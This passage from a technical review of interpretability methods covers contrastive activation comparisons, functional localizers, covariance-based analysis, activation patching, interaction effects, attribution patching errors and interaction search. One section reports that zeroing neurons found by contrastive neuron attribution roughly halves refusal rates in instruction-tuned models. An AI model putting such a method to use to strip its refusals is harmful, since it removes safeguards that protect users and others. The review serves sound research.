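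Ten stories per condition is very few, and the researchers call for a broader set. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports better results from a similar method in 20 models, where the selected units generally contributed to both understanding implied meaning and reasoning about beliefs. The localizer evidently works for some abilities and materials but not others, and the only way to tell which is to remove the units.

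Large models contain a few units with enormous activations on almost any text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that comparisons of activation tend to select these outliers, and that removing them would damage nearly any ability. Kryvosheieva and colleagues have a reasonable answer for their own data. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and ran the localizer again. If the localizer were mainly selecting outliers, it should have selected the same units again, but the overlap was 1.03 percent.

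### Contrastive neuron attribution

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, applied the idea behind contrastive activation addition to single neurons. Their method, *contrastive neuron attribution*, records the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of each prompt and scores each neuron by its difference of means, $\Delta_j$. It keeps the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest $|\Delta_j|$ across all layers. The score is not divided by a standard error, so neurons with large activations tend to rank higher. To limit this, they first exclude any neuron among the most active 0.1 percent on at least 80 percent of a varied set of prompts.

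They compared harmful with harmless requests in eight instruction-tuned models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Setting the selected neurons to zero cut the refusal rate by more than half in six models and by 36 and 44 percent in the other two. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within one point of its original value. Contrastive activation addition at full strength reduced MMLU accuracy almost to zero, but full strength means quite different things for the two methods. *Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research's summary of its own work, adds that amplifying the neurons still degrades the output, for reasons the developers don't yet understand.

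### What equal averages hide

All three methods compare an average in one condition with an average in the other, and each gives zero when its two averages match.

| Method | What it compares | When it gives zero |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Average residual stream | The average vector is the same |
| Functional localizer | Average magnitude of a unit | The average of $\lvert a \rvert$ is the same |
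| Contrastive neuron attribution | Average activation of a neuron | The average of $a$ is the same |

The covariance between two components is $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] - \mathbb{E}[a_i]\,\mathbb{E}[a_j]$. Its first term averages a product of two activations, and none of the scores contains such a product. The covariance can therefore take any value the variances allow without changing the scores, even if its sign reverses, as in the two-unit example.

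Because the localizer uses absolute values, it detects some differences that the other two methods miss. Suppose a unit alternates between +1 and −1 in one condition and between +3 and −3 in the other. Its average activation is 0 in both, but its average magnitude rises from 1 to 3, so only the localizer detects it. However, the localizer misses a unit that is always +2 in one condition and always −2 in the other, which the other two methods detect easily. The localizer also measures each unit separately, so, like the other two methods, it can't detect a change in how two units vary together.

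Averages over a finite sample of prompts are never exactly equal. A method that always keeps the top 0.1 percent of neurons will therefore return a list even if the conditions differ only in their covariances, and that list will be noise. Repeating the selection on separate halves of the data, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, would reveal this.

### Large changes with little effect

The opposite mistake is to select a component that changes a lot but hardly affects the output. Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by multiplying its change in activation by the gradient, while a contrastive score uses only the change in activation. If one neuron changes by 5 where the gradient is 0.01, its estimated effect on the output is about 0.05. If another changes by 0.2 where the gradient is 4, its estimated effect is about 0.8, but it ranks far below the first neuron when they are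 ranked by change.

An informal experiment posted to an online forum compared the two factors in Gemma 2 2B on prompts about US state capitals. It reported many neurons with a large change and a tiny gradient, and many with the reverse, and neither kind affected the answer. This is weak evidence because the project took about 20 hours and covered few prompts.

Herring and colleagues ran a better test by applying their method to the base versions of the same models, before instruction tuning. They found late-layer neurons with similar activation differences between harmful and harmless requests. Scaling these neurons up or down changed the topic or wording of the output but never made the model refuse. They conclude that tuning gave an existing structure a new function. Neurons with similar activation differences can therefore have quite different effects on behaviour.

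The removal results are less decisive than they appear, because seven of the eight base models refused at most about 20 percent of the requests to begin with, which left little to reduce. In the eighth, Qwen2.5-72B, removing the neurons lowered the refusal rate from 35.4 to 21.2 percent.

### What contrastive methods are for

Contrastive methods are still useful for their intended purpose. Herring and colleagues needed just eight prompts of each kind for most of their tasks, and their method uses only ordinary runs of the model. A person who wants to steer a model needs one direction that works, whether or not it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour.

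There may be many such directions. Besides the difference of averages, Cheng and colleagues obtained two steering vectors by training. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean identical directions). But the pathways through which they acted overlapped by about 90 percent, and the pathway found for one vector also worked for the others. For this behaviour, then, simple averaging led to much the same pathway as training.

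It is a mistake to treat the ranking as a complete list of the components that matter. The score can't distinguish an irrelevant component outside the top 0.1 percent from one that matters in a way that leaves its average activation unchanged.

### Comparing covariances

An obvious repair is to compare the covariances as well. The idea goes back to *contrastive principal component analysis*, which Abid and colleagues proposed in 2018. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. The contrastive version looks for directions along which one dataset varies a lot and a background dataset varies little. If $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the activations in two conditions, it chooses the unit-length direction $w$ that maximises

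$$w^\top(\Sigma_A - r\,\Sigma_B)\,w,$$

where $r$ sets the penalty for variation in the background. The answer is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets.

Take two neurons that average 0 and have a variance of 1 in both conditions, with a correlation of +0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Every score in the table above is zero if their magnitudes match too. With $r = 1$,

$$\Sigma_A - \Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

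and the leading eigenvector is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The variance along this direction is 1.8 in A and only 0.2 in B, so the method finds the changed relation immediately.

Xenos and colleagues build on this for steering, but they use the covariances for a different purpose. They find several directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and then project the difference of averages onto them:

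$$v = P(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{all}}),$$

where $P$ is the projection and $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average of the class averages. The purpose is to remove whatever else happens to differ between the examples. To test this, they gave a set of training examples a strong bias towards one topic. The score of an unprojected vector fell by 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306, while the projected vector scored 0.543. On the full AxBench test with Gemma, the projected vector scored 0.84 where plain contrastive activation addition had scored 0.48.

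This is a real improvement, but $v$ is still zero whenever the averages match. With the two neurons above, the projection would contain exactly the right direction, but projecting $v$ onto it would still give zero. Adding a vector couldn't restore the relation anyway, because adding the same $s$ to every activation moves the average without changing the covariance. Turning a negative correlation into a positive one requires an intervention that depends on each neuron's current value.

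Comparing separate covariance matrices can also miss a change that matched prompts would reveal. Suppose a neuron is +1 or −1 equally often in both conditions but always switches sign between the two prompts of a pair. Its average is 0 and its variance 1 in each condition, so neither comparison finds anything. But if $U$ and $V$ are its activations on the two prompts of a pair, the variance of $U - V$ is 4, whereas it would be 0 if the neuron never changed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the general formula:

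$$\mathrm{Cov}(U - V) = \mathrm{Cov}(U) + \mathrm{Cov}(V) - \mathrm{Cov}(U, V) - \mathrm{Cov}(V, U).$$

The last two terms depend on how the prompts are paired, so analyzing each condition separately cannot recover them. In all 21 of its comparisons, that study found that paired differences spread over more directions than activations within one condition. It notes that this result does not show whether an intervention along those directions would work.

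*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) provides a little evidence on how often covariances differ where averages don't. It measures how large the difference between two covariance matrices is relative to their average size, and checks the result by shuffling the labels. On this measure, the two neurons above would score 1.25. A set of Shakespeare texts scored 1.24 in a GPT model and 1.27 in BERT, an older language model, far more than with shuffled labels. But for hate speech, the class averages had largely converged, and so had the covariances. In these data, the covariances mostly differed where the averages already did, which is less worrying because comparing averages would already show a difference.

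Covariances are also harder to estimate than averages. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 averages but about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and a researcher with a few hundred prompts can estimate only a small part of that structure. Estimation is easier for a handful of components chosen in advance, or for a specific pair of quantities such as a head's queries and keys.

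### Comparing a head's responses across prompts

*Representational similarity analysis* is another method from neuroscience. It asks which prompts a component treats alike, and it can use many conditions at once. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, used it to look for attention heads that represent a concept such as "antonym" in the same way whatever the format of the prompt. Their prompts contained several worked examples of a concept, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions. For each head they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs $v_i$ and $v_j$ on every pair of prompts, then compared the results with a table of which prompts share a concept:

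$$R_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad D_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{same concept} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{score} = \rho(R, D).$$

The score is Spearman's rank correlation over all distinct pairs. A head scores high if its outputs for "hot → cold" in English and in French resemble each other more than either resembles its output for "apple → fruit".

This method doesn't solve the problem of equal averages. If every output is rescaled to length 1 and prompts are chosen independently, the average cosine between two conditions is the dot product of their average outputs, and the average cosine within a condition is the dot product of its average output with itself. When these averages match, prompts from the same condition are on average no more alike than prompts from different ones. The method also examines each head separately, so it can't detect a change in how two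 heads vary together. It does add the ability to separate a concept from the format in which it appears.

Ranking heads by concept score gave very different results from ranking them by activation patching. In two Llama models, many heads with high concept scores had low patching scores. Patching with several formats instead of one hardly helped, since 89 percent of the top 100 heads stayed the same. Opiełka and colleagues concluded that patching overlooks the heads that represent the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the work to four models and seven concepts. The ten heads with the highest concept scores and the ten with the highest patching scores shared one head in one model and none in the other three.

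But a low patching score for a concept head is a mistake only if the head matters for the output, and the same researchers found signs that it may not. In the 2025 study, concept heads sometimes encoded the right concept while the model gave the wrong answer. The model can use the information in these heads, however. When the researchers summed the heads' outputs from multiple-choice antonym examples and added the result to a different prompt about the word "salty", the probability of "sweet" rose by 35 points. The equivalent vector from the patching-selected heads mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, a leftover of the multiple-choice format. The "sweet" result doesn't show that the model relies on the concept heads in normal operation, because the researchers inserted the vector themselves, at a strength and layer chosen for its effect.

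*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by removing heads. The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, and people had done a version of the same task while researchers recorded their brain activity. The study gave every head in 17 models a patching score, a concept score and a brain score. The brain score measures how closely the similarities between a head's outputs for eight patterns match the similarities between people's brain responses. Brain scores had almost no correlation with patching scores (0.017 on average).

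The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

A head can therefore carry a pattern that is also found in people's brains, and that a similarity analysis detects clearly, yet have only a small effect on the model's answer. Some heads that attended to the odd symbol out were even less important than random heads. This is a fairly strong argument against the criticism that patching overlooks the concept heads, because patching measures effect on the answer, and the heads it ranked highest did have the largest effect.

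That reply is incomplete, because removing the concept-ranked heads did more damage than random removal in all 17 models. Some of that damage may come from heads that rank high on both lists, since a fifth of a model's heads is a large set. Some may also come from heads that matter only in combination, which patching one head at a time can miss.

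## Activation patching and interactions between components

Activation patching scores a component by its effect on the output, so it avoids the main weakness of comparing averages. But if a component's activation is the same in both runs, noising, denoising and attribution patching all give it a score of exactly zero, however necessary the component is. Head 4.11 at "went", discussed earlier, is an example.

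Ablation can detect such a component because it measures something different from patching. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) patched and ablated the same components and found that the two scores differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across its five test cases. It attributes this gap to the difference between the two operations, not to an error in either score.

Even if researchers choose a corrupted prompt that changes the component's activation, the score can mislead them, because the same swap may have a large effect or almost none depending on the state of the other components.

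### What noising and denoising measure

Noising tests a component while the rest of the network processes the clean prompt, and denoising tests it while the rest processes the corrupted one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "the rest" to mean whatever reaches later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, that is the residual stream entering its layer and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Every component in a transformer has such a bypass, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

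With the noising effect $N_c$ and the denoising effect $D_c$ as defined earlier, subtracting one from the other gives

$$I_c = N_c - D_c = y(x) - y\big(x;\, a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big) - y\big(x';\, a_c \leftarrow a_c(x)\big) + y(x').$$

This is the *interaction effect*, and measuring it takes four runs: the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt, and one swap in each direction. It follows that $N_c = D_c + I_c$. Denoising measures only what the component does by itself, which causal-inference researchers call its *pure indirect effect*, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction.

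A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state, and a negative one means that it has a smaller effect. Suppose the component and the rest are both "on" in the clean run and "off" in the corrupted run, and the output is 1 or 0 according to a simple rule:

| Rule | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
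| OR: either is enough | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |

Under the AND rule, switching off either part (noising) breaks the output, but restoring one part alone (denoising) does not recover it, so denoising misses a component that needs a partner. Under the OR rule, restoring one part is enough to recover the output, but switching one off has no effect because the other still produces it, so noising misses a component that has a substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda had already used these two structures to explain disagreements between noising and denoising.

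### When the interaction is zero

The interaction can also be described geometrically. Let $\delta_c$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_r$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Both changes add to the same residual stream $z$, which the rest of the model turns into an output $\Psi(z)$.

The noising effect is $\delta_c$ times an average gradient, taken with the rest of the network in its clean state. The denoising effect is $\delta_c$ times another average gradient, taken with the rest in its corrupted state. The interaction is therefore $\delta_c$ times the difference between these two gradients. How fast a gradient changes is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, so

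$$I_c = \delta_c^\top \bar H\, \delta_r,$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. For example, take a stream with a single dimension, $\Psi(z) = z^2$ and a corrupted value of 0. If the component adds 1 to the clean run and the rest adds 2, the four outputs are 9, 4, 1 and 0. The interaction is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4, which equals $\delta_c \times 2 \times \delta_r$, since the second derivative of $z^2$ is 2.

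The formula gives zero if the change of prompt leaves the component or everything else unaffected, as in the two-unit example. It also gives zero if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when the later layers act as a linear function plus a constant. Softmax, layer normalisation and the MLPs are all nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect the effects to add in a real transformer. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads from their clean to their corrupted outputs, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they had moved the heads.

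Many toy models have almost no interaction between components. Researchers often test localisation methods on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into weights, because they can work out the correct circuit from the program. Tracr gives each variable its own direction in the stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only when an operation combines a component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for instance to compare two counts. Across 129 compiled programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. A localisation method can thus do very well on these benchmarks without handling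 interactions.

### How much the two rankings disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by noising and by denoising, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order. One of their tasks, Greater-Than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The corrupted version changes the first year to 1701.

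| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
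| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

When the two prompts are nearly identical, both $\delta_c$ and $\delta_r$ are small, so the rankings agree, as the formula predicts. But closely matched prompts also leave more components unchanged. On the indirect object task, noising and denoising nearly agree when the names are swapped, and noising leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. With three unrelated names, noising ranks one of those heads second. Agreement between the two scores can therefore mean that the prompts are too similar to reveal part of the circuit.

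The figures for individual heads, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, show what the interaction consists of. Each corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
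| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 copies the right name to the output. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the right name's lead by 2.575, the largest increase from any head. Corrupting its output in a clean run (noising) lowers the lead by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for nearly all of the loss. A researcher who used only noising would rank the head twelfth and might conclude that it was a minor part of the circuit.

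Head 8.6 has the opposite pattern. Noising ranks it first, whereas denoising ranks it below most heads that have nothing to do with the task. The head acts as a gate, helping to turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. Denoising restores it in corrupted prompts, which contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so redirecting attention there can't bring either name to the output.

Denoising also misses most of the heads that detect the repetition. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. Head 4.11's effect is almost entirely interaction, so denoising misses it, just as it misses head 8.6. Denoising ranks the other three S-Inhibition heads 7th, 8th and 10th. When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, noising ranks all five of these heads in its top seven, which suggests that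 it can find components that act through others.

The denoising effect varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than its average. The averages are reliable because they come from 1,000 pairs, but a study with a handful of prompts could easily rank the heads differently.

### Backup heads and group effects

After Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers, they found eight heads outside the other groups that now had a direct effect on the output above 2 percent. They called these Backup Name Movers, though only four behaved much like Name Movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that these four ranked 4th to 12th by denoising but 15th to 128th by noising.

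It would be natural to conclude that the Name Movers were hiding their substitutes, but that requires a test on the heads together. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the noising effects of two components, or two groups of components, and $N_{AB}$ is the effect of corrupting both at once, then

$$N_{AB} = N_A + N_B + X_{AB}.$$

The cross-interaction $X_{AB}$ is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. It's positive if each component matters more once the other is removed, as in an OR structure, and negative if each matters less, as in an AND structure. These signs are the reverse of those for $I_c$ above because of how Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the two quantities. With larger sets, every subset of two or more components can contribute its own term.

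Three of the four name-mover-like backups, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had a cross-interaction of at most 0.02 with the Name Movers. They have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, so they aren't really substitutes, and their low noising scores must reflect a dependence on something else. Other heads do change when the Name Movers are knocked out. The noising effect of head 10.2 rises from +0.05 to +0.31, and head 11.2 goes from hurting the model (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

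The largest change of this kind is in head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, whose effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the compensation therefore seems to come from heads that stop opposing the right name, and less from spare heads that start supplying it. This is an inference from these figures and would need a direct test.

Head 8.6's cross-interactions show its role as a gate more clearly than its single score does. Its cross-interaction with Induction head 5.5 is −0.503, since head 8.6 depends on the signal from head 5.5. Its cross-interaction with head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, is +0.630. The Negative Name Movers attend to names in the same way as the Name Movers, and removing head 8.6 roughly halves the harm they do.

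Group effects can be large enough that patching more heads lowers the logit difference less. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their values from the corrupted prompt lowered it by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it wasn't caused by a few odd prompts.

The explanation is that the other 118 heads switch from helping to hurting when the circuit is corrupted, which no list of single-head scores would predict. Corrupting these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit works but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. In the second case, they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

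The same study found a milder case among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small in the Greater-Than task. Removing the second MLP alone (number 1, counting from zero) worsened performance by 0.374, removing the third alone by 0.517, and removing both by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). Each partly makes up for the loss of the other, so scoring them separately understates their combined effect.

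### Errors in attribution patching

All the figures so far come from exact patching. Attribution patching adds its own errors because it approximates the true response with a straight line. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can miss important components and proposes a remedy for each.

Attention saturation is common among queries and keys. Suppose a head attends over two positions, and the attention score at one exceeds the score at the other by 5. Softmax gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.993, where the slope of the curve is only about 0.0066. If the corrupted query lowers the difference by 10, the weight falls to 0.007. Attribution patching would use a straight-line approximation and estimate a fall of only 0.066, about a fifteenth of the real change.

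Kramár and colleagues address this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the straight-line approximation only for whatever comes after. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, it reduced false negatives among the attention components on the task they examined.

A separate problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in estimating the indirect effect can then greatly distort the total. For example, a component may raise the output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later components, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large, it becomes 0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01, one-tenth of the true value.

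To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. Of the three most seriously underrated components that the method recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled.

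Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that repairs close to the component are incomplete because most of the error arises further downstream. The next term in the approximation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_c^\top H\,\delta_c,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation, and so includes the response of every later layer. In three families of models, this network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750 percent. The comparison doesn't settle how well the earlier repairs work, though. Zhang and Wang left Kramár and colleagues' method out of their main experiment because it scores components at a different level of detail.

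Their own correction adds the missing term. It needs one additional backward pass for each component they correct, or several if they split a large change into steps. They measured the error on the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
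| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The correction substantially improves the estimates in the first two rows. On Pythia-410M, the change in activation was too large for a single step, which made the estimate worse. On factual recall, the correction hardly helped, and an error of nearly half the range is enough to make a ranking doubtful.

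Head 4.11 is again one of the casualties. Exact patching ranked it 7th in GPT-2 small, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction brought it back to 12th. (Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head, whereas Wang and colleagues classed it as a Previous Token head.)

They also propose using the size of the missing term divided by the size of the original estimate as a warning sign. For head 4.11, this ratio was 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40 percent of components, including 89 percent of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large, but a false alarm requires only a little extra computation.

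*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't use second derivatives. The paper reports that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts within a task. The method patches a few well-chosen components exactly and uses their errors to correct the estimates for the others.

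None of these repairs removes the interaction between components. The correction term contains $\delta_c$ twice, so it describes how a component's effect varies nonlinearly with its own activation, whereas the interaction term contains both $\delta_c$ and $\delta_r$. A perfect version of attribution patching would reproduce exact patching, so it would put head 9.9 in the same misleading place. Zhang and Wang note that patching components jointly adds a term for every pair, which their method leaves out.

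### Patches that remove the problem under study

Patching sometimes measures a real effect without answering the researcher's question. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies how models handle contradictory examples. A prompt might give four solved arithmetic problems with the operator hidden, three implying addition and one implying multiplication, and then ask a question that requires the same operator. One bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across their tests. In 81 percent of the cases where Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on these arithmetic problems, it followed the bad example.

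Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the heads that fail to resolve the conflict. Patching a clean activation into an earlier head that only encodes the conflict would improve the answer, because the later heads would no longer have a conflict to resolve. Denoising would therefore give that earlier head a high score, even though it isn't the kind they were looking for. They call such scores systematic false positives, but they argue this without reporting a patching experiment to support it. The earlier head does affect the answer, so its score is false only as evidence about conflict resolution.

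They instead used direct logit attribution, which leaves each head's normal input intact, to find the heads whose support for the correct operator fell most when the prompt contained the bad example. Removing a few of the late-layer heads they found improved performance by up to a relative 10.33 percent, while removing random heads made it worse. The gains varied a lot and were at most about 2 percent in Qwen3-4B.

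Their remedy has its own drawback, because direct logit attribution ignores any effect a head has through later components. They instead found the earlier heads by multiplying how much attention a head pays to an example by how much its output changes when that example is wrong. Removing those heads reduced the late heads' shift towards the wrong operator, a dependence that logit attribution alone would have missed.

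### Patches that activate dormant pathways

A patch can also make the model do something it never normally does, particularly when researchers patch a single direction within a component instead of the whole component. For example, a layer might have two neurons. The first is +4 on one prompt and −4 on the other, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but would add 0.5 to the logit difference for each unit of activation.

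Swapping the whole layer has no effect, since it changes only the first neuron, which nothing uses. But suppose a researcher swaps only the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which weights the two neurons equally. The difference between the prompts is $(-8, 0)$, and its projection onto that direction is $(-4, -4)$. Adding this to $(4, 0)$ gives $(0, -4)$. The second neuron now has an activation that neither prompt ever produces, and the logit difference falls by 2. The patch has an effect because the direction combines a neuron that varies with the prompt and a neuron that can change the output, even though the layer plays no part in the model's normal computation.

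In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) credit Makelov and colleagues with demonstrating this kind of interaction in 2023. Researchers have since disagreed about whether to call it an illusion, because the patch does change the model's behaviour as intended. Someone who only wants to steer the model may not care which pathway produces the change, but it would be wrong to claim that the model normally uses this layer.

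Grant and colleagues take much the same position, and treat the problem as part of a wider one, which is that interventions often create activations unlike any the model produces on its own. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41$r$ from the centre. They prove that something similar must eventually happen for almost any shape of natural activations. They also tested three common methods, and in each case the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

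The difference between altered and natural activations doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it lies in directions that have no effect on later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway or changes the model's behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't check. As a partial remedy, which they describe as an initial step, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones while a method learns which directions to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the difference without lowering the method's accuracy. A modified version also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks.

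Patching an entire attention head is safer because the head really does produce the inserted vector, but the combination may still be unnatural. Two of the four runs in the interaction formula pair a component in one state with a network in the other, and the model may never enter either mixed state by itself. A large interaction could therefore partly reflect how the model responds to a state that doesn't otherwise occur. The measurement would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the component does in ordinary use.

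### The cost of searching for combinations

Measuring how each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads interacts with the rest of the network takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, about twice as many as noising alone. Finding out which heads interact with each other takes far more, because there are 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and each pair or set needs its own run on each prompt. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons make about 680 million pairs.

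In large models, even exact patching of each component individually is impractical. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. No increase in computing power would therefore make an exhaustive search practical.

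A common shortcut is to test components one at a time and then test combinations of the best ones. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) uses this two-stage search to find small sets of heads whose removal improves a model's performance. It acknowledges that the first stage can discard heads that help only when removed together, and that a failed search therefore doesn't show that no such set exists.

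Another approach is to remove many components at once from the start. In models that process both images and text, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing a single head made no significant difference for most samples. It instead removes a large share of the heads together, so that the remaining heads are less able to compensate for the missing ones. When it removed more than half of the heads at a time, it needed fewer heads to explain the model's behaviour equally well.

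The SPEX family of methods, which dates from 2025, searches for the interactions themselves. It assumes that only a few of the possible combinations matter. Let $f(S)$ be the output when the model keeps only the parts in the set $S$, out of $n$ parts. The strength of an interaction among the parts in a set $T$ is then a Fourier coefficient:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S).$$

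If $T$ contains one part, this compares the average output with and without that part. If $T$ contains two, it compares the average output of runs that keep both or neither with that of runs that keep exactly one. The averages cover every possible state of the other parts, whereas an ordinary patching score uses only one state.

The averaging also limits the effect of noise. *SPEX* (2025) notes that small errors in the outputs stay small in these coefficients but can grow in measures of AND-like interactions. The cross-interaction described above has this weakness for large sets. For five components, it adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so an independent error of 0.1 in each output produces an error of about 0.57 in the total.

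When few coefficients are large, an algorithm can recover them without trying every set. With 100 parts, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to learn interactions among up to five of them, although there are about 75 million sets of exactly five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs only about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It runs the model with random subsets of its parts masked, trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from the mask, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

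This works because important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. In tests on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member of a top interaction left another top interaction more than 80 percent of the time. However, those tests masked words and image patches, and the pattern may not be as strong among attention heads.

The assumption could also cause the method to miss the cases that are hardest to find by other means. Suppose removing either of two components changes the output, but removing both restores it, as happened with some swaps in the two-unit example. Each component's average effect is then zero, and only the pair's coefficient is nonzero. Decision trees add splits one at a time, and a first split on either component would not improve the fit.

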